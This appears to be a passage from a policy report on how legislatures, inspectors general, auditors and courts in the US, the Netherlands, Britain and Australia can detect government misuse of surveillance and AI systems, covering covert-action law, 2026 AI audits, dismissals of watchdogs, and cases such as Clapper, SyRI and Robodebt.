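President Gerald Ford's administration gave the committee many documents but urged it not to publish its findings on the telegrams or on plots to assassinate foreign leaders. The committee published both. A parallel House inquiry under Otis Pike also fought the White House over secrecy, but with less success. In January 1976 the House voted not to release the inquiry's final report without the president's clearance, and the public read it only because someone leaked it.

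Congress changed the law as a result. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required warrants from a special court for much national security wiretapping inside the United States. These reforms made the same abuses harder to repeat, but they came too late for most of the victims. The FBI had ended Cointelpro four years before the investigation began, and the telegram programme had run for three decades before the NSA stopped it in 1975, during the investigation.

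### The covert-action statute

Church's committee had to find out which secret programmes existed. A later law requires the president to tell Congress about one type, operations meant to influence events abroad without revealing the American role. Congress passed the current version in 1991, after the Iran–Contra affair. In December 1985 Ronald Reagan had signed a document approving, after the fact, the CIA's part in a missile shipment to Iran. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed the document.

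The procedure now works as follows:

1. The president signs a *finding*, which states that the operation supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. In an emergency he can decide first, but he must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. It cannot approve past operations or authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a statute.
2. The finding names each agency that will fund the operation or play a significant part. It also states whether the president expects to use third parties outside the government's control, such as a foreign state.
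3. The president reports the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation begins.
4. In extraordinary circumstances he may restrict the report to the *Gang of Eight*: the party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The other committee members receive only a general description. After 180 days he must give them access or explain in writing why the restriction should continue.
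5. If he gives no notice beforehand, he must inform Congress "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.
6. He must report any significant change to the operation in the same way.

The committees can object to an operation but cannot veto it, although Congress can later refuse to fund it. The law also prohibits covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media.

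The restricted notice can leave overseers almost helpless. In 2003 officials briefed Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on warrantless surveillance by the NSA. The programme was not a covert action, but the administration told only a few members of Congress about it, much as it would have with the restricted notice for covert actions. Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff. He kept a copy of the letter, but the public did not learn of the programme until the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005.

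### A similar law for AI

Deeks proposes that Congress adapt this approach to high-risk uses of AI in national security. Officials at the highest level would approve these uses in writing and notify Congress. The table applies the main steps of the covert-action law to AI.

| Step | What Congress would learn | How officials could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Written approval | Who authorised the system, for what purpose and for which agencies | Call it a pilot or ordinary office software, or describe its purpose so broadly that almost any search fits |
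| Notice before use | That the system exists, while Congress still has time to object | Claim an emergency, or add AI to an existing programme and say that nothing new has begun |
| Gang of Eight notice | The same facts, but for only eight members | Exclude technical staff and keep renewing the restriction |
| Report of significant changes | New data sources, new groups of targets or more autonomy | Make the change through many small updates, none of them significant alone |

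Much would depend on how Congress defined high-risk AI. Officials would design systems to fall just outside a definition that was too narrow, while one that was too broad would send the committees more notices than their staff could read. Patel's objection that a battlefield command system may run continuously also applies. Congress could partly address it by requiring approval for each purpose. A system approved to find missile launchers would then need new approval before anyone used it to track protesters.

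Like a register entry, a notice to Congress would not have revealed the analyst's search, but it would have given a committee an official purpose to compare with the log. It would also help subordinates, because an officer ordered to use AI against a politician could ask to see the written approval. A faction that had seized a drone fleet would not file a notice, and a committee waiting for one might never learn of the seizure.

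### The bills before Congress

Congress has not enacted Deeks's proposal, but several bills would require some of the information it calls for. On 22 July, the House voted 219 to 206 to pass its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill. It would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Whether that programme would catch misuse depends on what counts as an incident, because a system that works properly while an official uses it to spy on a rival may never generate a fault report.

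The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 12 June. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that this version directs the department to set up a department-wide system for using agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill on 14 July, mainly over the war with Iran.

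In mid-November The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, and Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). Lau and colleagues describe members still negotiating on 1 December whether to add limits on chip exports. The AI reporting programme could therefore pass or fail because of a dispute about something else.

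The House Intelligence Committee approved an authorisation bill for the intelligence agencies in July. ExecutiveGov reports that the bill would increase funding for advanced AI models and create a chief AI officer for the agencies. It would also bar the agencies from hiding financial information from the congressional intelligence committees. This could expose unexplained spending on computing power, but the committee's staff would learn little from a budget line about whom a system targeted unless they kept asking questions.

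In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would require companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million and meet other conditions to disclose who can access their models' internal parameters and training, and to certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the companies would have 72 hours to report security incidents such as theft of a model, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour. These reports could help reveal a hidden loyalty that someone at the company had trained into a model. But they would go to the Pentagon, so they would be much less useful if the Pentagon's own leaders were responsible for the hidden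 loyalty.

Schiff's HALO Act comes closer to requiring a record of what officials do. It would make the Defense Department document how it reached decisions and selected targets when it used weapons with AI, so that someone could review them after an engagement. The department would also have to review a weapon again after significant changes to its AI. MeriTalk reports that the Act's ban on profiling people solely for constitutionally protected activities would also cover intelligence and other support the department gives other agencies, which would make it harder to evade the ban by searching on another agency's behalf. The targeting records would stay in the department, though, and a committee would probably have to demand them.

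### Staff and party loyalty

A committee that obtained these records would need people who could understand them. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, now does some of that work. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026, which plans to assess AI failures quickly through contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. The caucus has no subpoena power, and some of its contacts may work for the organisations involved. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, had declined to rule out a special AI committee, but some incoming chairs opposed one because it would take work away from their own committees.

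Party loyalty can distort oversight even when the staff are good. Members of the president's party may avoid an investigation that would embarrass him, while his opponents may allege misuse before they have proof. Joseph McCarthy, who chaired a Senate investigations subcommittee in 1953 and 1954, used hearings to accuse officials of communist sympathies on little or no evidence. False accusations are also easy to make about AI, because the effects of biased data can look like the result of a partisan order. A committee that alleges an order before checking the data could ruin an innocent official and make its next warning easier to dismiss.

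Some legislators will publish records that embarrass a president of their own party. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Trump administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. That dispute was over export policy rather than misuse of a government system.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

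In the Netherlands, a member of the governing coalition helped uncover a harmful automated system. Article 68 of the Dutch constitution requires ministers to give parliament information that even one member requests, unless this conflicts with the interests of the state. The member does not need the support of their party's leaders.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents who had made small mistakes could lose the whole benefit and have to repay tens of thousands of euros. The model contributed to the harm, but so did officials who applied the benefits law in an all-or-nothing way and a separate fraud team that stopped payments to whole groups of parents who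 used the same childminding agency.

Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat whose party was in the government, and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party pursued the affair in parliament for years. Ministers gave them incomplete and sometimes incorrect answers. They compared these answers with evidence from parents, the parents' lawyers, and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, then asked again. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. That use meets the definition of misuse, although there is no sign that anyone used the model for private or partisan ends.

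A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath that November. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the government, the courts and parliament, which had passed laws that made too little allowance for hardship. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, about eight years after the tax authority introduced the model.

Cabinet minutes published that April showed that ministers had complained in 2019 about critical questions from members of their own coalition, including Omtzigt. In 2017 a legal adviser at the tax authority had also warned in a memorandum that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but members of parliament did not see the memorandum until 2020.

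## What can inspectors general and auditors establish?

An official with the right to read the Dutch tax authority's files could have found the legal adviser's warning years before parliament did. Most large US agencies have such an official, called an inspector general. In the interior ministry example, an inspector general could copy the log of the analyst's search, compare it with his open cases and ask him to explain it, all without a leak, a lawsuit or a majority in Congress. But she would need a reason to look at that analyst, and she would have to stay in office long enough to finish the investigation.

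### Powers and limits

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general access to their agency's records. From 2010 the FBI disputed the extent of this access and withheld some wiretap and grand jury material from the Justice Department's inspector general. The department's lawyers largely sided with the FBI in 2015. Congress overruled them the next year with a law that guarantees access to all records unless another statute expressly limits inspectors general's access.

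An inspector general can also subpoena documents from companies, including an AI supplier. Most inspectors general cannot force a contractor's employee or a former official to testify, so the analyst could resign and refuse to talk.

Inspectors general normally choose what to review, often after a complaint, although Congress orders some reviews. They report to Congress twice a year. If they find an especially serious problem, they report it to the agency head, who must send that report to Congress within seven days. They can make recommendations and refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department, which also answers to the president, but they cannot punish anyone or switch off a system.

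Agency heads usually cannot stop an inquiry, but the heads of the Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and Treasury departments can block one that touches certain sensitive matters, such as intelligence. The CIA's director can also block one to protect vital national security interests. In either case, Congress must receive an explanation. In 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno cited law enforcement concerns when she used her power to hold back for several months a finished report on alleged links between the CIA and cocaine traffickers. Blocking an inquiry alerts Congress to a possible problem, so an official with something to hide might prefer to hand over records slowly.

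GAO, Congress's audit office, is outside the executive branch, and the president cannot dismiss its head, the comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term. This makes GAO harder for a president to silence than an inspector general. GAO accepts requests from a committee's senior minority member as well as its chair, which gives a party without subpoena power another way to get facts. It can sue an agency for records, but not for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, so inspectors general can usually see more of an intelligence agency's work.

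### Four audits from 2026

For *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), the Department of Agriculture's inspector general examined all 82 AI uses that the department had listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. Between July 2025 and March 2026, inspectors interviewed officials and compared the department's records with federal rules. They found that 73 of the 82 uses had no authorisation to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's security risks. Two of the other nine lacked required paperwork. The inspectors also picked eight uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions, and found that the department had not carried out or documented the required reviews to determine whether they were high-impact.

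They could not verify that the inventory was complete, because the department compiled it by asking staff once a year to report what they used. The department agreed to add an AI checklist to its technology purchases, which should catch new products but might miss a free tool or a model that staff built themselves. The missing authorisations show that nobody had formally checked whether the systems were secure, but not that anyone broke into a system or misused one.

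VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, that clinical staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs were using with patient information. Inspectors interviewed leaders and reviewed internal messages, meeting minutes and an app in which staff shared prompts. Of the 135 prompts in the app, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes. The department had not classed either tool as high-impact, although it had classed another AI tool that drafts medical notes that way. Its leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

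The inspectors then searched the department's system for reporting medical errors, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety because the system had no category for AI and the department could not identify which records AI had helped to write. If a chat tool had harmed a patient, staff might have recorded the harm without mentioning the tool.

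In January, three months after starting its *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), VA OIG warned the department of a potential risk to patients rather than waiting for the final report in June. Officials started involving their patient safety centre, and the department set April 2027 as its target for the remaining work.

The third audit concerned the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined five of the 225 AI uses in the IRS's inventory, all of them high-impact uses that help the agency choose its cases. According to ExecutiveGov, two of the five had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under older rules. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that IRS staff said they had checked the quality of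 their data, but four of the five uses had no testing documents to support this. The IRS promised to finish the assessments by November 2026.

Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026. GAO's audit, published on 14 October, gave outsiders this figure, which they could not have found in the public AI inventory because the department is exempt from it. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, so its detailed answers cover under 3 per cent of the total.

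Those answers were still informative. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. These answers are not admissions of misconduct, because the principles, which come from a 2021 memorandum, are not binding and some projects were at an early stage.

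GAO also found weaknesses in the Pentagon's internal oversight of AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts and that 29 of 64 planned efforts remained incomplete. A council meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

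### What these audits did not test

An agency could pass all four audits and still use AI against a minister's critics. The auditors mostly asked whether officials had assessed, authorised and monitored systems the agencies had declared. None of them set out to find deliberate misuse or hidden systems.

Auditors sometimes find systems that an agency left out of its inventory. *GAO Report Reveals Gaps in IRS AI Workforce Planning, Inventory Management* (Collins, 2026) describes an earlier GAO audit that found the IRS inventory omitted AI tools used in criminal investigations. GAO could also see uses withheld from the public. Of the 126 active uses in the June 2025 inventory, it counted 65 that were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. To find a deliberately concealed system, auditors would need evidence that does not rely on self-reporting. Network traffic logs are one such source.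 In 2024 TIGTA recommended that the IRS use them to find staff visiting outside AI sites.

The table sets the evidence used in each audit beside a test that might reveal deliberate misuse.

| Agency | Main evidence in the 2026 audit | A test that might reveal misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Declared uses, authorisation records, interviews | Compare network traffic and invoices with the inventory |
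| Veterans Affairs | Shared prompts, interviews, error reports | Compare a sample of actual prompts with each user's duties |
| IRS | Documents for five declared uses, interviews | Check whom the models selected and who changed the criteria |
| Pentagon | A survey on ten uses, policy documents, interviews | Compare the system's tasks with the orders that authorised them |

The lack of these documents could still help someone misuse a system. If nobody recorded how the IRS tested a model that selects taxpayers, an inspector who later suspects tampering cannot compare the current version with the original.

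TIGTA has come closer to examining what officials do with their powers. It reviewed an agreement under which the IRS shared taxpayers' addresses with ICE. The IRS used automated matching, which was not described as AI. ICE asked about more than 1.2 million people and received addresses for about 47,000, according to the Associated Press' *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*. TIGTA found that the matching had accepted some incomplete or inaccurate addresses as valid, an error that could be seen only by checking individual records.

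### Reading the files

The Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, showed in 2007 how much reviewing individual files can reveal. Congress had ordered him to review the FBI's use of national security letters, which let it demand telephone, financial and credit records without a judge's approval. The case did not involve AI, but as with the analyst's search, a reviewer can tell whether the official had a proper reason for the request only by reading the file.

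Fine's team visited four FBI field offices and read 77 investigative files containing 293 letters from 2003 to 2005. They compared the letters with the underlying investigations and with the records the FBI received. They found 22 possible violations of law or policy that the FBI had not reported. FBI field offices nationwide had identified only 26 over the same three years. Some of the 22 were the fault of companies that sent more than the FBI had asked for. In others, agents had exceeded their powers, for example by demanding full credit reports in counterintelligence cases when the law allowed this only in terrorism cases.

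The team also found that the FBI had sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", in which it claimed an emergency and often promised that a subpoena would follow. In many cases there was no emergency and nobody had requested a subpoena. A further report in 2010 found that the FBI had used such a letter to get phone records of American reporters in Indonesia during a leak investigation.

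Fine blamed carelessness, confusion and poor supervision, and did not conclude that agents had set out to break the law. But his method could also have caught deliberate violations, because he read the requests instead of asking the FBI whether it had a policy.

Reading a random sample of searches can reveal common misuse but is likely to miss rare misuse. Suppose the ministry's analysts make 50,000 searches a year and ten of them are favours to the minister. An inspector who reads 300 at random has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the ten (1 − (1 − 10/50,000)³⁰⁰). If improper searches were as common as the violations in Fine's sample, about 7.5 per cent, she could expect to find more than 20. To catch rare ones, she would have to choose which searches to read, perhaps starting with those that name politicians or journalists.

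Even when an inspector finds the right files, the motive can remain disputed. In 2013 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported that IRS staff had selected applicants for tax-exempt status for extra scrutiny because names such as "Tea Party" suggested conservative politics. The auditors had written evidence of these criteria. The Justice Department later found mismanagement but no evidence of a political motive, and charged nobody. In 2017 a second TIGTA report found that staff had also used criteria that caught left-wing groups, which the first audit had not examined. An auditor who looks only for the bias that people have complained about can misrepresent it.

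### The dismissals of January 2025

Inspectors general depend on the president for their jobs. On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, including those at the departments of Defense, Agriculture and Veterans Affairs. The emails cited "changing priorities". A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, but Trump gave neither.

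Eight of the dismissed officials sued. The administration argued that the Constitution gives the president all executive power, that inspectors general use some of that power when they investigate and issue subpoenas, and that Congress therefore cannot make him wait or explain before he removes them. It also argued that a judge could not order him to reinstate them. The democratic case for this view is that voters can remove a president but not an inspector general who pursues a private agenda. Trump also had a precedent in Ronald Reagan, who dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited in 1981, though he reappointed several, and Congress had not yet passed the notice rule.

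An inspector general cannot overrule the president's policies. Her main power is to tell Congress what she has found. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing her, which lets Congress ask whether he is doing so because of her findings. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law by dismissing eight inspectors general without this notice. She declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. A president who breaks the rule may therefore still succeed in removing an inspector general.

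The offices at Agriculture and Veterans Affairs kept working after losing their inspectors general, and went on to produce two of the critical AI audits. By the time of the Veterans Affairs audit, the Senate had confirmed Cheryl Mason, a former adviser to the department's secretary, as its new inspector general. The audits are some evidence that career auditors can still embarrass an agency. Because they dealt with security paperwork and patient safety, they are weaker evidence that auditors would investigate the president's allies.

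Withholding money is another way to put pressure on inspectors. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports federal inspectors general, and the council's website, where many of them publish their reports, temporarily went offline.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes and has access to classified records. In January 2014 it publicly concluded that the NSA had no adequate legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, contradicting the secret court that had approved the programme. It did so only after Snowden had revealed the programme.

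The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In late January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left one Republican. The administration argued that the law creating the board does not expressly protect members from dismissal and that the president must be able to control those who exercise executive power. In May federal judge Reggie Walton ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, because the board could not review the executive independently, as it was created to do, if the president could dismiss its members at will. The D.C. Circuit suspended his order in July while it considered the government's appeal.

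Without a quorum, the board cannot take most formal decisions, such as starting a new investigation. Its staff can finish some existing work, and in May 2025 they published a report on facial recognition at airports. But if a secret AI programme came to light, the board could do little about it until it had a quorum.

### Direct access in the Netherlands

The CTIVD is a standing independent committee that inspects the Dutch intelligence agencies. Its staff can search the agencies' computer systems directly, without having to request specific documents, so an agency has less warning of what the staff are looking for and less chance to leave something out.

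In September 2020 the CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence oversight body, reported on large data sets that the civilian and military intelligence agencies had obtained by hacking. Most of the people in them were of no interest to either agency. Dutch law gave the agencies at most a year and a half to assess the data for relevance, after which they had to destroy whatever they had not found relevant. The CTIVD found that the agencies had unlawfully declared entire data sets relevant, which let them keep everything.

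The responsible ministers disagreed and adopted a policy that let the agencies keep using the data. The CTIVD's investigators could publish their findings but not enforce them. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, learned of the breach from the public report and filed a complaint with the committee's separate complaints department, whose decisions are binding. In June 2022 the department ordered the agencies to destroy five data sets.

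This breach did not involve AI either, but an inspector with the same access could examine a secret AI system without relying on the agency's account of it. The delay of nearly two years also shows why inspectors need the power to order a remedy. Access does not guarantee that inspectors will find problems, however. British inspectors had regularly visited MI5, the domestic security service, but did not learn of serious failures in how it stored intercepted data until MI5 told them in 2019. MI5's senior managers had known for more than a year.

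### Inspectors who use AI

Auditors have begun to use AI to process their own evidence. Inspectors at VA OIG ran interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses through Copilot Chat, one of the two tools they were reviewing. VA OIG says colleagues reviewed standard prompts beforehand, and inspectors then checked the output against the original material. The office also uses the tool in its audits of individual healthcare facilities, according to *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026). GAO has its own laboratory for testing AI tools, according to its August strategy (GAO, 2026).

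This could help a small team read far more than 300 files. But checking a summary against its source catches invented statements more easily than omissions, and the software may omit the one line that reveals an improper request. The veterans' inspectors say their use of AI is not high-impact because it is never the principal basis for their decisions. That is reasonable if they read the important evidence themselves, but less so if the software selects which evidence they read.

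An inspector's prompts can also reveal whom she suspects. If she uses a chat tool that her agency runs, she needs to know whether its administrators can read her prompts.

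## What can courts uncover, and what stops them?

Unlike inspectors general, whom President Trump could dismiss by email, federal judges serve for life and only Congress can remove them. A judge can order an agency to hand over documents and make officials answer questions under oath, but she cannot open an inquiry on her own. Somebody has to bring a case first, usually a person who knows the government has harmed them.

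Suppose the border police get hold of the ministry analyst's list and detain a reporter on it for six hours at the airport. In a US federal court, her lawsuit would go roughly as follows:

1. She files a complaint that sets out what happened, which law the ministry broke and what she wants the court to do. The judge dismisses the case if the account is not plausible.
2. In *discovery*, each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. She asks for every log entry that contains her name. If the ministry refuses, the judge can order it to comply.
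3. At trial, her lawyer questions the analyst about the log. If he lies, he risks prosecution.
4. The judge or jury decides. If the judge decides the facts, she publishes written findings, which legislators, reporters and other victims can use.

Facts that come out in court are usually reliable, because the other side has a strong reason to challenge them. But the ministry can pay the reporter to drop the case before anyone testifies, and the public may then learn nothing.

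### Proving that the government watched you

American federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has *standing*. She must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury caused by the defendant. The reporter at the airport has no difficulty showing this, but someone whose name merely appears on the analyst's list might struggle to.

The leading case, *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), concerned Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a 2008 provision that let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued because they regularly spoke to people the government was likely to target. Some had paid to fly overseas to talk in person.

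The Supreme Court rejected the case 5–4. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs relied on a chain of guesses: that the government would target their contacts, would use Section 702 to do it, would get a court's approval, would succeed in intercepting messages, and would catch the plaintiffs' messages among them. They could not prove the first guess because the list of targets was secret. Their travel costs did not help their case, because they had chosen to spend the money in response to a fear that the majority considered too speculative. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought interception was about as likely as most future events that courts are willing to predict.

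The government could tell the judge privately whether it was watching the people suing it. Justice Alito objected that a terrorist could then sue to find out whether he was a target. That danger is real, but the same reasoning also keeps people whom the government has no good reason to watch out of court.

The majority also said that criminal defendants could still challenge Section 702, because prosecutors had to tell them when they used evidence from it. But prosecutors did not start doing so until late 2013, after Snowden's disclosures. Agron Hasbajrami, a New York resident whom the FBI arrested in 2011, had already pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge and was in prison when he learned that some of the evidence came from Section 702. Common Dreams' *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional* recounts that a judge ruled in December 2024 that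 searching the data for his communications without a warrant had violated the Constitution. She still let prosecutors keep the evidence because she found that agents had acted in good faith.

A leak can supply the missing proof. Amnesty's challenge had failed, but one in 2015 succeeded because Verizon customers could use the order Snowden leaked to show that the NSA had collected their call records.

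People who suspect biased enforcement face a similar obstacle. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants charged with selling crack cocaine asked for the prosecutors' records to show that they had been singled out because of their race. The Supreme Court held that they first had to produce some evidence that prosecutors had spared similar suspects of other races. To obtain the selection records, an opposition donor who suspects that an AI system picked him for a tax audit would probably first have to identify government supporters with similar finances who were not audited. The best evidence of that would be in the records themselves.

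In Britain, by contrast, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, can read their secret files and does not require complainants to prove that anyone watched them. In 2015 it told Amnesty International that GCHQ, the British eavesdropping agency, had lawfully intercepted its communications but kept them longer than its rules allowed. Amnesty's American branch had needed this kind of fact in *Clapper* and could not get it. The tribunal tells complainants they were watched only if it finds something unlawful. Everyone else hears that it has made no determination in their favour, so a terrorist cannot use the tribunal to check whether he is a target.

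### State secrets and deference

A plaintiff with standing can still lose her evidence to the *state secrets privilege*, which lets the US government withhold information whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security, and should avoid reading the document if the danger is clear without it.

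Reynolds arose from the crash of an Air Force B-29 in Georgia in 1948. The widows of three civilian engineers killed in it asked for the accident report. The Air Force replied that the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court let it withhold the report though no judge had read it. In 2000 one engineer's daughter found the report, which the Air Force had since declassified. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance and revealed almost nothing about the equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005, partly because details of how the bomber worked might have been sensitive in the early Cold War.

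The state secrets privilege can cover facts that are already widely known. Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo Bay prisoner whom the CIA had tortured, wanted two of the agency's former contractors to testify for a criminal investigation in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him there. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government block the testimony, accepting that confirmation from insiders could damage the trust of foreign intelligence services. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the government mainly wanted to avoid further embarrassment. The decision suggests that the government could refuse to confirm in court that a secret AI system exists, even after the system's manual had leaked.

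A plaintiff who overcomes one of these barriers can still be stopped by the other. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 for intercepting internet traffic. An appeals court accepted in 2017 that the foundation had plausibly claimed an injury. In 2021 the same court ended the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. A lawsuit against the interior ministry could fail in a similar way. The reporter needs the log to show that the analyst searched for her, but she can demand it only once she has a case. If she gets it from a leaker instead, the ministry can claim that the contents are too secret for the court to consider.

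Judges also tend to defer to the executive about what security requires. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travellers from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. As a candidate, Trump had called for a ban on Muslims entering the country, but the majority accepted that security concerns could reasonably explain the policy. The usual justification for deference is that judges lack access to intelligence and experience in security, and that voters can't remove them if they are wrong. Deference makes sense when the question is which country's passports are easy to forge. It makes much less sense when the dispute is about motive, because an official who has abused a security power can nearly always give a security reason for what he did.

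### SyRI: a system the judges could not check

Dutch judges had to decide whether SyRI (System Risk Indication) was lawful without seeing how its secret risk model worked. SyRI combined government records, such as those on work, tax, housing, debts and benefits, to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. Officials could investigate anyone the model flagged. The government used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods and did not tell people when the model flagged them.

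Few residents could have shown that SyRI had harmed them. But Dutch law lets organisations sue in the public interest, so a coalition of civil rights groups brought the case in 2018, and a trade union joined it. The government refused to publish the model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud. They objected that nobody outside the government could verify how the model reached its results, and that the law lacked adequate safeguards to make up for this. The state denied that the system used machine learning, but the judges could not establish whether this was true. The government's secrecy therefore helped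 the claimants win, though it would have ended a case like this in an American court.

The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. But Lighthouse Reports and its Dutch partners reported in 2022 that officials had kept using a slightly altered version in some neighbourhoods. The judgment did not find that anyone had used SyRI to target particular people for improper reasons, but the judges had no way to check because they did not have the model.

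Some American judges may soon face this problem, because in most challenges to an agency's decision they review only the record that the agency compiled. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to that record, which would document each AI system's purpose, its versions, and how the agency evaluated and monitored it. Judges would then defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards. The dossier would have given the Dutch judges much of the information they lacked, but, like a register entry, it would not reveal an analyst's improper search.

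### Robodebt: eight years from launch to findings

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows how long a court can take to rule on an unlawful system even when hundreds of thousands of people know it has affected them. The scheme used simple automation, not machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

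Australian benefits depend on what people earn each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She owes nothing, because she had no income while she was claiming. Robodebt would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculate that the government had overpaid her. She would then receive a bill unless she could find old payslips to prove otherwise.

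| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first tribunal decision against averaging | July 2015 to March 2017 | 1 year 8 months |
| To the first case in the Federal Court | March 2017 to February 2019 | 1 year 11 months |
| To the government's concession in court | February to November 2019 | 9 months |
| To the appointment of a royal commission | November 2019 to August 2022 | 2 years 9 months |
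| To the commission's report | August 2022 to July 2023 | 11 months |

The longest delay before the concession came after people had started winning appeals. From March 2017, members of the benefits appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and continued to send out bills.

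Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, took her case to the Federal Court in February 2019. The government recalculated her debt as zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. It also cancelled the debt of a second claimant, Deanna Amato, but it had already taken her tax refund to pay the debt, and her lawyers kept the case going. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful, and the court made a public order to that effect. The government later agreed to refund or cancel debts worth about A$1.7 billion.

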